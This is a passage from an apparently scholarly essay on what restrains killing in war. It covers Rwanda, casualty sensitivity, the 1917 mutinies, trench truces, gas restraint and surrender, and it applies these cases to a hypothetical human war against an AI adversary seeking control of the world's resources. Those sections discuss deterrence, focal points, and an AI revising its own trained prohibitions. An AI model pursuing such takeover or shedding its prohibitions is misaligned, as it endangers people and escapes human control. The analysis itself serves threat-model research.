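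Rwanda offers similar evidence on a smaller scale. In the southern prefecture of Butare, the prefect opposed the genocide and largely held it off for about two weeks, until the government dismissed him. Straus's interviews suggest that the attacks in Butare then involved more people than anywhere else in the country, an average of 38 per cellule compared with 22 nationally. He had few interviews from each prefecture, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the delay was probably not due to a shortage of willing men. Of the communes that the government still controlled, Straus found only one, Giti, where no genocide took place.

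Better evidence that killers can be scarce would be a case in which leaders ordered a massacre and officials cooperated, but too few people were willing to carry it out. Such cases might be missing from the record because leaders who expect to be refused do not give the order. Leader Maynard cites a finding that states have targeted civilians in only a fifth to a third of wars. Leaders' private papers from wars in which states did not target civilians could show whether any leaders wanted a massacre but held back because they expected their troops to refuse. If hardly any did, a shortage of willing killers was rarely the reason for their restraint.

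Police records could provide another test. Several dozen German police battalions served in the occupied east, and some probably had many more refusers than others. If the battalions with the most refusers killed about as many people as the rest, their commanders must have found it easy to replace the men who refused. To test machines, researchers could repeat the delegation experiments in realistic military simulations, giving the same unlawful orders to current AI models and trained drone crews.

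## Whether losses make armies and publics stop

Organisers of mass killing can usually find people to do it, but soldiers also die, and their deaths may turn an army or a public against a war. The idea that losses stop wars combines three claims: losses reduce public support, they can break an army, and a discontented public or a broken army ends the war. There is decent evidence that losses reduce support and wear armies down, though both effects depend heavily on whether people still expect to win. The evidence that wars then end is much weaker.

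### How support falls as deaths rise

Casualty sensitivity is how much a side's support for a war falls as its own losses rise. The political scientist John Mueller measured it in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) by comparing American polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars with the number of American casualties at the time of each poll. According to passages quoted in Miller (2007), *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, support for the two wars started at about the same level and fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold.

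The relationship is logarithmic, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties has the same effect as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Mueller counted the wounded as well as the dead, but the rule works equally well for deaths alone if the ratio of wounded to dead stays constant. Suppose 75 per cent of the public supports a war when 100 soldiers have died.

| Soldiers killed so far | Support for the war | Fall in support from the next 100 deaths |
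|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 45% | 0.06 points |

Support would drop below half at about 4,600 deaths, then fall much more slowly. It would take another 90,000 deaths to bring it down from 45 to 30 per cent. If Mueller's rule is right, public opinion is much better at restraining small wars than large ones.

Mueller's explanation, which Econlib quotes from his later work on Iraq, is that reluctant supporters stop backing a war early, and more deaths do less to change the minds of the more committed supporters who remain.

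One weakness of the rule, which Miller points out, is that the number of casualties can only go up. If support falls over time for another reason, such as the war's cost or a lack of progress, the fall will also seem to follow casualties. Miller adds that support for the Iraq war fell much faster per casualty than support for the earlier wars had.

The Second World War is a harder case for Mueller. It killed about 400,000 Americans, but Miller cites a Gallup poll from early 1944 in which only 14 per cent thought they would later see American entry as a mistake. Even then, more than 20 per cent would have accepted an offer from Hitler to stop fighting where his armies stood. Losses may have had some effect, but Americans clearly tolerated far more of them than they did in Korea or Vietnam.

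Personal danger probably also turns people against wars, at least those who face it directly. Mueller found no significant link between opposition and a person's own risk of being drafted. But Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker had a better test in *Caught in the Draft* (2011), because the Vietnam draft lottery of 1969 assigned that risk at random. Young men whose numbers made them likely to be called up became more opposed to the war than men with safe numbers.

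### Whether people expect to win

The main rival explanation is that people judge losses by what they seem to achieve. In *Success Matters*, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) reanalysed public polls on Iraq and ran their own series, asking Americans how many military deaths they would tolerate. Tolerance depended on whether people thought the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they expected it to succeed.

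They also divided the war into major combat, the occupation, and the period after the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004. Deaths were associated with falling approval of President Bush during the occupation, but not in the other two periods. Louis Klarevas objected in *Casualties and Polls* that this division was artificial.

The flat result after the handover is also weaker evidence against Mueller than it looks. American deaths rose from about 850 at the handover to about 1,100 by the presidential election in November. Under Mueller's rule, that increase would lower support by less than 2 points, which most polls are too imprecise to detect.

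American support for the Korean War gives a clearer comparison. According to History News Network, it stood at 66 per cent in August 1950, when about 5,000 Americans had died. By December it was 39 per cent, after China had entered the war and inflicted a series of defeats. It recovered a few months later, when American forces were advancing again, even though deaths had passed 20,000. Mueller's rule predicts a fall of only 9 points when deaths quadruple, and it can't explain the recovery, whereas the prospect of winning can.

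But survey respondents may say a war will succeed because they already support it. They may also know little about the losses. In a 2004 survey, the political scientist Adam Berinsky told some Americans the true number of deaths in Iraq, and this did little to change their support for the war. He thinks people mostly follow the politicians they trust. If so, losses would matter mainly when they divide political leaders, which would make their effect slower and less certain.

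### What an unpopular war costs a government

Falling support removes some leaders from office. As Norpoth (2012) notes, Harry Truman and Lyndon Johnson both lost popularity during unpopular wars, and their party then lost the White House. But a new government doesn't have to stop the war. By August 1968, most Americans polled by Gallup said sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake. The last U.S. combat troops left in 1973, and about 21,000 of the 58,000 American deaths came after Richard Nixon took office.

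People who dislike how a war is going may want to escalate it. According to a 1994 RAND study quoted by History News Network, the losses in Korea led to "a desire to escalate" rather than calls for withdrawal.

The Communist side won in Vietnam despite losing far more people. In a 1980 article on the search for a "breaking point" in Vietnam, Mueller estimated that its military deaths came to 2.5 to 3 per cent of its pre-war population. American commanders had expected such losses to make it give up. The United States had chosen to fight and could survive leaving the war. The North Vietnamese leaders were fighting for control of their country and could not be voted out.

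### The French mutinies of 1917

Soldiers can stop a war more directly than voters can. In April 1917 the French army attacked along the Chemin des Dames, a ridge in northeastern France. It gained little ground and had about 147,000 men killed, wounded or missing in two weeks, according to Smith in *Chemin des Dames/Mutinies*. Over the following weeks, tens of thousands of soldiers refused to go up to the front line and instead demonstrated behind it for leave, better food and peace.

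Estimates of the scale of the mutinies vary. Smith counts incidents in nearly half of French divisions and puts the number of mutineers at 25,000 to 30,000. The historian André Loez told Manceron (2014), in *Les mutineries de 1917*, that two thirds of infantry divisions on the Western Front had some trouble. The two may differ because of how they treat divisions with only one incident. The historian Guy Pedroncini, whose figures History Learning Site reproduces, found incidents in 68 of 112 divisions (61 per cent), but 17 of these had only one. Excluding those lowers the share to 46 per cent. Only 26 divisions were seriously affected or worse.

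Losses alone don't explain which units mutinied. Kaufmann (2011), in *André Loez 14-18 Les refus de la guerre une histoire des mutins*, reports that only 22 of 85 affected units had fought on 17 April, at the start of the offensive. Another 19 were fully at rest and 8 were in a quiet sector. Many of these men had seen heavy fighting earlier in the war, so they may have been reacting to years of losses, or to the prospect of more.

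The army tried 3,427 soldiers and sentenced 554 to death. It shot 49 of them, according to Smith and 1914-1918-online's *Military Justice*. Chemin des Dames' *Questionnaire Complementaire Mutineries* (2017) gives lower counts of 23 and 27, probably because it is hard to tell which of the soldiers shot in those months were executed for mutiny. By any of these counts, the army executed fewer than one in ten of the men it condemned.

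General Philippe Pétain took command in mid-May. According to WWI Today, he assured soldiers in a directive of 19 May that he would not waste their lives and that tanks, heavy guns and aircraft were coming. He also insisted on courts whose death sentences needed only his approval. Loez disputes his reputation for leniency and says that he never ordered a general halt to attacks. Roads to the Great War (2023) notes that Pétain launched two limited offensives later that year.

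Historians disagree about what the mutineers wanted. Loez sees a huge protest against a war that would not end, and points to a petition in which more than a thousand soldiers asked for an honourable peace. Smith thinks the men wanted peace, but not on just any terms, and that most remained loyal to the war's aims. Their actions fit Smith's account better, because no demonstrations took place in the front lines. Most would also have returned to the trenches if the Germans had attacked, according to The Independent.

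This is the kind of case needed to support the consent theory, because the army refused to attack while it could still hold its ground. The soldiers had power for a few weeks and helped make their commanders more careful. But they used it to oppose attacks with heavy losses, and France fought on for another seventeen months and won. Refusing to attack would end a war only if both armies did it, as some soldiers on both sides did in local truces between the trenches.

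### Russia in 1917

The Russian army did stop fighting. *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, Aleksandr Astashov's article on Russian soldiers in 1914-1918-online, gives official figures of 3.6 million men captured or missing during the war, nearly a quarter of those drafted. Many of them were cut off in the long retreat of 1915 and did not choose to surrender. Astashov also estimates that between 200,000 and 350,000 soldiers wounded themselves, mostly in the hand, to escape the front.

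Desertion accelerated after the February Revolution overthrew the Tsar. The authorities had detained about 195,000 men leaving the war zone by 1 March 1917 and 365,000 by 1 August, a rise from about 6,000 a month to 34,000. The new government hoped that a successful offensive would restore the army's morale, but the attack failed after some early gains. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Revolution in the Army*, the offensive sped up the army's disintegration.

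Astashov also describes how events at home undermined the army. Most soldiers were peasants, who saw their service as a family duty and expected their families to be looked after in return. Shortages and rising prices broke that understanding. Many soldiers came to see merchants and landowners as a worse enemy than the Germans, and hoped that leaving the war would lead to land reform.

When the Bolsheviks took power in the autumn of 1917, they offered peace, and the Russian army dissolved. This is the best evidence that a broken army can end a war. But the war ended on Germany's terms, after German troops advanced in February 1918 against hardly any resistance until Russia signed a treaty giving up a great deal of territory. The civil war that followed killed several million people, mostly through hunger and disease.

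### Whether the Germans refused or were beaten in 1918

The German army held together until its offensives failed in the summer of 1918. About 340,000 of its soldiers surrendered between 18 July and the armistice in November, according to 1914-1918-online's *Prisoners of War*. The military historian Wilhelm Deist described a "hidden military strike" in which about a million men withdrew from the fighting by deserting, straggling or avoiding the front.

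In *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, an article on German soldiers in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Steffen Bruendel thinks this goes much too far. The front never broke completely, and most of the men missing between July and November were prisoners rather than deserters. The historian Alexander Watson attributes the surrenders to exhaustion and a loss of hope. He finds that most units surrendered in good order, with their junior officers taking part, which looks very unlike a strike against those officers.

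Others give more weight to the Allied attack. History Ireland's *How the Central Powers were defeated, July–November 1918* reports that more than 500 tanks and control of the air helped the Allies break the German line near Amiens on 8 August, where they took more than 16,000 prisoners that day. Jonathan Boff argues in *The morale maze* (2014) that morale alone can't explain the defeat and that there was no single tipping point. Even Watson (2014), in *The German collapse in 1918*, stresses that the German army was outgunned and outnumbered while fresh American troops kept arriving.

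The two explanations are hard to separate, because being beaten is a good reason to give up. The timing suggests that defeat came first. German soldiers had endured terrible losses at Verdun and on the Somme in 1916, yet many were enthusiastic again in March 1918, when they thought one more attack would end the war. They began surrendering in large numbers once the attack had clearly failed. Even so, Watson, in *Stabbed at the Front*, notes that 2.5 million men were still in the field in the west at the armistice, mostly on foreign soil. If all of them had been willing to fight to the end, the war would probably have lasted into 1919.

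The armies that lost most in the First World War were not the first to break. Russia's army broke before Germany's or France's, although Russia's military deaths were a little over 1 per cent of the country's population, compared with about 3 per cent in Germany and 3.5 per cent in France. Serbia lost a larger share than any of them and had its whole territory occupied in 1915, but its army regrouped abroad and fought until the end. Losses made soldiers want the war to be over, but whether they stopped fighting depended on what they expected to gain by continuing and what was happening to their families.

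### Germany in 1944–45

In the Second World War the German army fought on through much heavier losses. Rüdiger Overmans, whose estimates most historians use, puts German military deaths at 5.3 million, about half of them in the last ten months. In January 1945 alone about 450,000 died, more than Britain or the United States lost in the entire war. The army did not mutiny on the scale of 1917, although hardly anyone could still expect to win.

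Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who studied German prisoners for the Allies, argued in 1948 that men fought for the small group of comrades around them. Omer Bartov replied in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed these groups too quickly for them to hold the army together. He put more weight on Nazi beliefs and brutal discipline. German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed during the Second World War, compared with 48 in 1914–18. This is some evidence that an army willing to shoot its own men can survive losses that would break a more lenient one.

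Fear of the enemy also affected whether soldiers surrendered. In April 1945 more than 300,000 German soldiers surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, while others fought on in the east, where they expected Soviet captivity or revenge. The same regime threatened both groups with execution, so the difference was probably due in large part to how they expected the enemy to treat them.

German civilians did not stop the war either. An American survey found that the bombing badly lowered their morale, but they mostly kept working. They had few ways to act on what they felt. The war ended only after Hitler, who had nothing to gain from a settlement, killed himself when Soviet troops were a few streets away.

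### Russia's losses since 2022

A government can also buy replacements for the soldiers it loses, as Russia has done during its war in Ukraine. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including up to 325,000 dead. The BBC and the Russian outlet Mediazona had confirmed almost 160,000 deaths by name. The BBC thought this was 45 to 65 per cent of the true number, which would mean about 245,000 to 355,000 deaths. By comparison, the Soviet Union had lost about 15,000 soldiers when it left Afghanistan in 1989.

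These losses have changed how Russia recruits. In September 2022 the government called up 300,000 men, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. It has since avoided a second large call-up by offering volunteers signing bonuses worth many months' pay in poorer regions. It also recruited prisoners and brought in North Korean troops. The dead therefore come disproportionately from groups with little influence in Moscow, which probably weakens the political effect of each death.

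In August 2025 about two thirds of Russians told the independent pollster Levada that they wanted peace talks, the highest share since the invasion, though more than three quarters still said they supported the army. Russia was still attacking at the end of the year. People may be afraid to answer polls honestly, and wanting talks doesn't mean they would accept Ukraine's terms.

In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. But the Ukrainian army continued to defend its lines, as the French army did in 1917. Desertion has weakened the army but has not made the government accept Russia's demands.

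### When machines take the risks

Drones and robots let researchers study public support for force when one's own side has no casualties. In survey experiments reported in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke had Americans read about a possible military operation and varied the type of force that would carry it out. People supported drone strikes more than an operation with ground troops, but drones had little advantage over piloted aircraft. This makes sense, because pilots attacking a weak opponent already run little risk.

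People's doubts about autonomous weapons also seem to depend on what the alternative is. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans opposed such weapons considerably less when he told them that the weapons would protect American troops.

Operations that put fewer of a state's own people at risk may also be easier to stop. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Erik Lin-Greenberg draws on wargames, survey experiments and case studies to argue that drones make states readier to use force but less likely to escalate afterwards. Players in his wargames retaliated less when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

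These studies are mostly about starting small operations, so they can't show how a public would behave in the fourth year of a war fought by machines. The nearest historical case is NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which lasted 78 days and killed about 500 civilians. NATO lost nobody in combat, but still stopped when it got what it wanted, Yugoslavia's agreement to withdraw from Kosovo.

### An adversary with no casualties to mourn

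Losses are most likely to make people stop fighting when their government could lose the war without disaster, especially if it has to win elections. Losses do little to stop a war when people think defeat would be worse than continuing, or when rulers can force or pay others to fight. A war between people and an AI adversary would more likely resemble the second kind. An AI that grieved for nobody would therefore lack a restraint that has often failed in such wars anyway.

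Losses often stop a war because people judge that more deaths won't bring victory, even when grief appears to be the cause. An AI adversary could make a similar judgement about its own losses, since destroyed machines take time and materials to replace. But it would have no voters to remove it for starting a war, and no soldiers who might refuse a dangerous attack because they were afraid to die.

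The change to an AI adversary could matter more for the human side. People would still be losing friends and relatives, so pressure to settle early would come mostly from them, and an adversary that knew this could demand more. They might keep fighting despite their losses if they expected surrender to be worse, as many German soldiers in the east did in 1945.

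## Whether restraint needs an enemy who can retaliate

The truces between the trenches of the First World War are the best-known case of reciprocal restraint, in which each side holds back from harming the other because it expects the same in return. Such restraint can arise without a peace settlement or a mutiny, but it seems to require an enemy who can retaliate. Most of the evidence supports this, though some armies have also spared enemies who could not have retaliated. If the requirement holds, reciprocal restraint would protect people from an AI adversary only while they could still hurt it.

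### How the trench truces worked

The British sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed the truces in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Soldiers spent only about a tenth of their time in combat in large battles, according to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of the book. The rest was small-scale fighting, in which they had some choice about how hard to fight. Ashworth estimated that about a third of British spells in the trenches involved some kind of truce.

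*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses this material to describe how the truces began. Some started with meals. By November 1914 both armies were bringing up rations after dark, and after a couple of quiet nights the British ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. In other places heavy rain stopped the fighting, and sometimes neither side resumed it when the weather improved. In one sector snipers on both sides left the hour from eight to nine in the morning free for "private business".

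That Christmas, soldiers from both sides met in no man's land. Crocker (2016) argues in *The Christmas Truce* that the truce grew out of the soldiers' professionalism and the conditions of static warfare, not defiance of their commanders. Lafon's *Christmas Truce*, however, describes such meetings as a form of disobedience. Both can be right, since a soldier who ignores an order to keep away from the enemy may still want to win the war.

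Commanders could easily stop truces that soldiers arranged by talking. They court-martialled several men and punished whole battalions. Unspoken truces lasted longer because they were harder to detect. One soldier noted in 1915 that the British could easily have shelled the crowded road behind the German trenches, but the Germans would then have cut off British rations.

Each side made sure the other did not mistake restraint for weakness. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. Gunners landed a few accurate shells to show what they could do. When one side went too far, the other often fired back two or three times as much. These exchanges usually died down, partly because many shots missed and partly because the side that had started them chose not to escalate again.

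A truce also had to survive troop rotations. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the men leaving explained the local rules to their replacements. The artillery was a bigger problem because it was further back and had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen therefore tried to stay on good terms with its forward observers and asked them not to start trouble. In some places the guns fired at the same target at the same time every day, which looked aggressive to headquarters but harmed nobody.

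Generals on both sides wanted the truces to end, but they could not easily tell whether a man was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol. Raids were much harder to fake. Ten to two hundred men would attack an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture its occupants, and came back with either prisoners or casualties. After a raid neither side knew what to expect, and the survivors wanted revenge. Axelrod thinks the British command ended the truces without quite meaning to, since it first ordered raids to show the French that it was doing its share.

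### Axelrod's repeated game

Axelrod explains the truces with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. In the trenches, the players were battalions, and cooperating meant shooting to miss. In his standard example, each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, attacking is better whatever the enemy does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the enemy holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the enemy attacks.

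Battalions facing each other across the same ground played many rounds, so each could reward or punish the other. The simplest way to do so is tit for tat, which means holding back in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. If the enemy plays tit for tat and the chance of another round is always *w*, a battalion that always holds back can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points over the whole contest. One that always attacks can expect 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), and one that attacks every other round, starting with the first, can expect 5/(1 − *w*²).

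| Chance of another round | Always hold back | Attack every other round | Always attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 9/10 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |

With these payoffs, tit for tat is stable when the chance of meeting again is at least two thirds. Stable means that if everyone is using tit for tat, nobody can do better by switching. A chance of two thirds gives an average of three rounds, so battalions that exchanged fire every day for a week would easily have met the condition.

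Constant attack is also stable, whatever the chance of another meeting, because nobody gains by being the only one to hold back. A truce therefore needs some way to start, and Axelrod shows that a small group can start one. When the chance of another round is nine in ten, players who use tit for tat do better than the constant attackers around them if about 5 per cent of their meetings are with each other. At the front, a shared mealtime or a week of rain could also have started a truce, which neighbouring units could then copy.

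Reciprocity depends on both sides expecting to meet again. Axelrod points out that people stop cooperating with a partner who looks unlikely to last, as Pompey's allies did when they thought his cause was hopeless. An enemy would likewise have little reason to fear later retaliation from a population close to destruction, so reciprocal restraint would fail when that population most needed it.

### What the model leaves out

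Several critics doubt that the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman (2008) argues that holding fire immediately reduced a soldier's own risk, so he was not tempted to shoot and did not need to think about future rounds. The political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same criticism in 1986, according to the political science website Good Authority. Axelrod argues that soldiers were tempted because weakening the enemy would help if a major battle followed in that sector. That may well have mattered to a general, but it probably mattered little to a private who had to put his head above the parapet to shoot.

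Gelman's account works less well for the artillery. A gunner some distance behind the line took little risk by firing, and the infantry in front of him would suffer the reply. The demonstrations of marksmanship and the practice of returning three shots for one also suggest that soldiers thought the threat of retaliation helped keep the peace.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) think that Axelrod's analysis is probably the best attempt to explain a real event with the game, but that its success is greatly overstated. They also point out that cooperation varies widely in situations that resemble the game, so it predicts behaviour poorly. This applies to the trenches, where some elite battalions kept attacking in sectors that other units had kept quiet. The game does not explain the difference, because both groups had much the same chance of meeting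 the enemy again. Lafon lists military norms, close supervision and anger at the enemy among the things that limited fraternisation.

Axelrod describes a truce during which a salvo landed and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologize, say he hoped nobody was hurt, and blame the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes this as real regret, and thinks long cooperation had led the two sides to care about each other, which the basic game leaves out. Truces may therefore start from a fear of retaliation and later depend on it less. But these men ate the same sort of food in the same mud, and could easily imagine what the other side was feeling.

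### Why nobody used gas on the battlefields of Europe

Both sides used poison gas heavily in the First World War after Germany released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915. In the Second World War, the main European powers had far larger stocks but hardly used them in combat, although the SS murdered more than a million people with gas in its camps. Disputed exceptions in combat include German operations against Soviet soldiers hiding in quarries in Crimea.

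One explanation for restraint is fear of retaliation. Most of the European powers had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had a new nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but in 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run its production, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. In July 1944 Churchill wanted to consider using gas, and his military advisers warned that Germany would retaliate against British cities.

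In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to military culture, meaning an armed service's settled ideas about how to fight. The German army planned for fast-moving campaigns, and gas would have slowed its own troops. British officers also tended to see gas as something to keep for retaliation. Legro compares gas with the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships, where both sides also began the war with limits, but those limits collapsed. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around long-range bombing, and the German navy had similar ambitions for its submarines.

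In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that gas had acquired a special stigma. Governments first agreed to ban gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had an effective one. Although the ban failed in 1915, it helped establish gas as a separate kind of weapon, one that leaders needed a special reason to use. This would explain why they treated it differently from high explosive and fire, which killed far more people.

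British planning in the summer of 1940 is some evidence against each explanation. General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops if they landed in Britain. One of his staff objected that such a break with British principles would make people wonder whether it mattered who won. But Churchill liked the idea, and the air force prepared to carry it out. Britain was apparently ready to use gas first against an enemy that could retaliate, even though its army had never much wanted the weapon. Germany did not invade, so we cannot know whether the taboo or the fear of reprisals would have stopped Britain from using it.

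### Enemies who could not reply

Wars outside Europe are a better test, because they include enemies who had no gas.

| Possible first user | Could the enemy reply with gas? | Did it use gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No, but the United States threatened to from 1942 | Yes |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Yes | Hardly ever |
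| Britain and Germany against each other, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Only to a small extent | No |

Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol, but from December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Ethiopia had no gas of its own and hardly any aircraft. Italy did not use gas against the British when it fought them in Africa a few years later. Japan used gas in China well over a thousand times by Chinese counts, but almost never against American troops.

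These comparisons support the retaliation explanation. The Japanese army had the same stocks in both wars and presumably a similar culture, so Legro's theory does not explain why it treated the two enemies differently. He may still be right about why restraint over gas lasted longer than restraint over bombing. Military culture seems to be the better explanation for which weapons a service wanted to use, and retaliation for which enemies it used them on.

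Price explains these cases by arguing that European governments saw the ban as a rule between "civilised" nations, which did not fully protect people they placed outside that group. This fits Ethiopia but is hard to test, because the countries that Europeans called uncivilised usually had no gas to retaliate with. The Italian government denied the attacks or excused them as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, which suggests it felt some pressure from the taboo, though not enough to stop.

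The last row of the table is the best evidence for the taboo. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking Iwo Jima in early 1945, where the Japanese were dug into caves and tunnels and gas would have been very effective. American planners had studied the idea, but Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and he kept that promise even though the United States had not ratified the Protocol. But Germany was still fighting, and might have taken American use of gas as permission to use its own. Japan could also have used more gas in China. After Germany surrendered in May, some American officers, including General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, were willing to consider gas for the coming battles. The war ended before the planned invasion of Japan, which would have been a harder test of the promise.

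Even where restraint over gas held, it did not save many Japanese lives. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries in a single night in March 1945. An agreed limit on one weapon can last a whole war while the killing continues by other means.

### Whether states keep rules that their enemies keep

James Morrow looked for reciprocity across many more wars in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). His data cover twentieth-century wars between states, up to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of opponents, the data include ratings of how far each side kept the rules on matters such as gas, prisoners, bombing and the treatment of civilians, from full compliance to none.

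He found that a side usually behaved better when its opponent did, and that this link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. He thinks a treaty helps by making clear what counts as a violation, which makes it easier to know when to retaliate. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, while their record on civilians was among the worst.

Part of this correlation may have another cause. Two governments that hate each other, or are fighting for survival, may both break the rules without either responding to the other. Many states also had no chemical weapons to use. Still, reciprocity would help explain the difference between gas and civilians. A government can usually control who releases gas, and its enemy will notice if someone does. But thousands of soldiers have the opportunity to kill a civilian, and the enemy often can't tell whether they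 acted under orders. The threat of retaliation is therefore least effective at preventing the killing of civilians, the violation that matters most for whether a population survives.

### Limits that people and an AI could both recognise

Retaliation can enforce a limit only if both sides know where it is. In the summer of 1940 Britain and Germany both still claimed to bomb only military targets, but many of these were in or near cities, and bombers often missed. On 24 August German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Within two weeks Germany was deliberately attacking London. The limit on gas was clear, because any use of it broke the limit.

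Schelling argued that limits in war usually depend on conspicuous stopping places, which he called focal points. A coastline is one, because an attack across the water is plainly different from a small advance on land. National borders are also focal points, as are the distinctions between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and conventional weapons. The two sides don't need to discuss them, as long as each expects the other to notice them.

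Goldstein argues that people and an AI adversary would have few focal points in common. He describes the choice between total and limited war as a game with these payoffs:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a total war** | 0.1 each | People 0.3, AI 0 |
| **People fight a limited war** | People 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 each |

This game differs from Axelrod's because neither side gains by attacking an enemy that holds back. It looks more like Gelman's account of the trenches. If each side is sure that the other will limit the war, both will do so, even if they expect never to meet again. Doubt can undermine this restraint, because with these numbers a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Focal points could make it confident enough.

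Schelling also thought that a limit works better when each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein expects this to fail with an AI adversary for several reasons. Any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians for people to spare in return for their own safety. An AI may have no cities or farmland, and its computers may be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. A germ that kills people would not hurt an AI.

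He may exaggerate some of the differences. He suggests that nuclear weapons might threaten an AI no more than other weapons do, but a nuclear explosion would destroy a data centre as thoroughly as a town, and one at high altitude could damage electronics and power lines over a very large area. An AI running on infrastructure like today's would also need electricity and communication cables, as people do. The grid could play the role in such a war that ration carts played in the trenches, since each side could cut off the other's supply but would expect to lose its own. This deterrent would last until the AI had power stations that people could not reach.

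Goldstein proposes creating other markers deliberately:

- **A list of prices.** The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1955 that the nuclear powers publish what they would destroy in return for each kind of attack. Goldstein suggests pairing each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. This doesn't need the two sides to be alike, only to know what the other values. It would fail if the AI could easily do without the cluster.
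- **A territory for AI systems.** Goldstein's example is Antarctica. Its border would be as clear as anyone could want, and fighting could stop there. But people would have to give a potential enemy a safe base, and its software would not have to stay inside.
- **Separate civilian and military AIs.** This marker looks the least promising. A conscript needs months of training, whereas a system that keeps accounts one day might be planning attacks the next, with nothing visible to show that it had changed sides.

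A more basic difficulty is that Goldstein assumes payoffs that make both sides prefer a limited war to a total one. Suppose instead that people could do the AI so little harm that total war was worth 0.45 to it whatever they did. The AI would then choose total war even if it were certain that people would hold back, and no marker would change that. Shared limits can help when both sides have something to lose, but they cannot replace the ability to hurt the enemy.

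### Restraint without a threat

Combatants may show restraint even toward people who cannot retaliate. Jessica Stanton, in *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016), finds that governments and rebel groups often avoid attacking civilians when they need support from a broad public at home or from foreign governments. An army that spares civilians for this reason is still responding to leverage, which is held by those whose support it needs. An AI adversary that wanted some people's cooperation might treat others better for the same reason, for as long as it needed that cooperation.

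A third party can also threaten to retaliate for a victim who can't. In June 1942, Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas against China, the United States would retaliate in kind. Japan's use of gas seems to have declined after the warning, but it did not stop, and the United States never carried out its threat. For people facing an AI adversary, the protector would probably have to be another AI system with comparable power and some reason to care what happened to them.

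That leaves restraint from conviction, like that of Dill's staff officer in 1940. The definition of an AI adversary allows for this. A system could want control of the world's resources and still refuse to use certain means to get it, if its training had left it with a firm prohibition. Its developers would have had to instill that prohibition successfully after failing to give the system the goals they intended. This is possible, because a ban on releasing a disease is much easier to specify than everything people want from the future. But if the system could revise its own prohibitions, people would be relying on one they could not enforce.

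## How surrender keeps wars from being fought to the death

People who can no longer win a war, or even retaliate, can still offer to stop resisting. An enemy that accepts gives quarter, which means it spares the lives of those who surrender. The historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Why Churchill Opposed Torture* that about 96 million people served in the armed forces during the Second World War, and that more than a third of them were prisoners at some point.

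Few of these people personally decided to surrender. In *Leaving the Fight*, Lynn distinguishes surrender by individuals, military units and states. He has no precise figures, but he thinks most prisoners of war become prisoners because their commanders or governments surrender them. Ending a war this way therefore depends on both leaders and soldiers trusting the enemy.

### What each side gives up

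A soldier who surrenders gives up his ability to fight in exchange for his life. He has to put down his rifle first, and he can't pick it up again if his captor then decides to shoot him. The captor also takes a risk, because he has to stop firing and approach someone who may be hiding a grenade.

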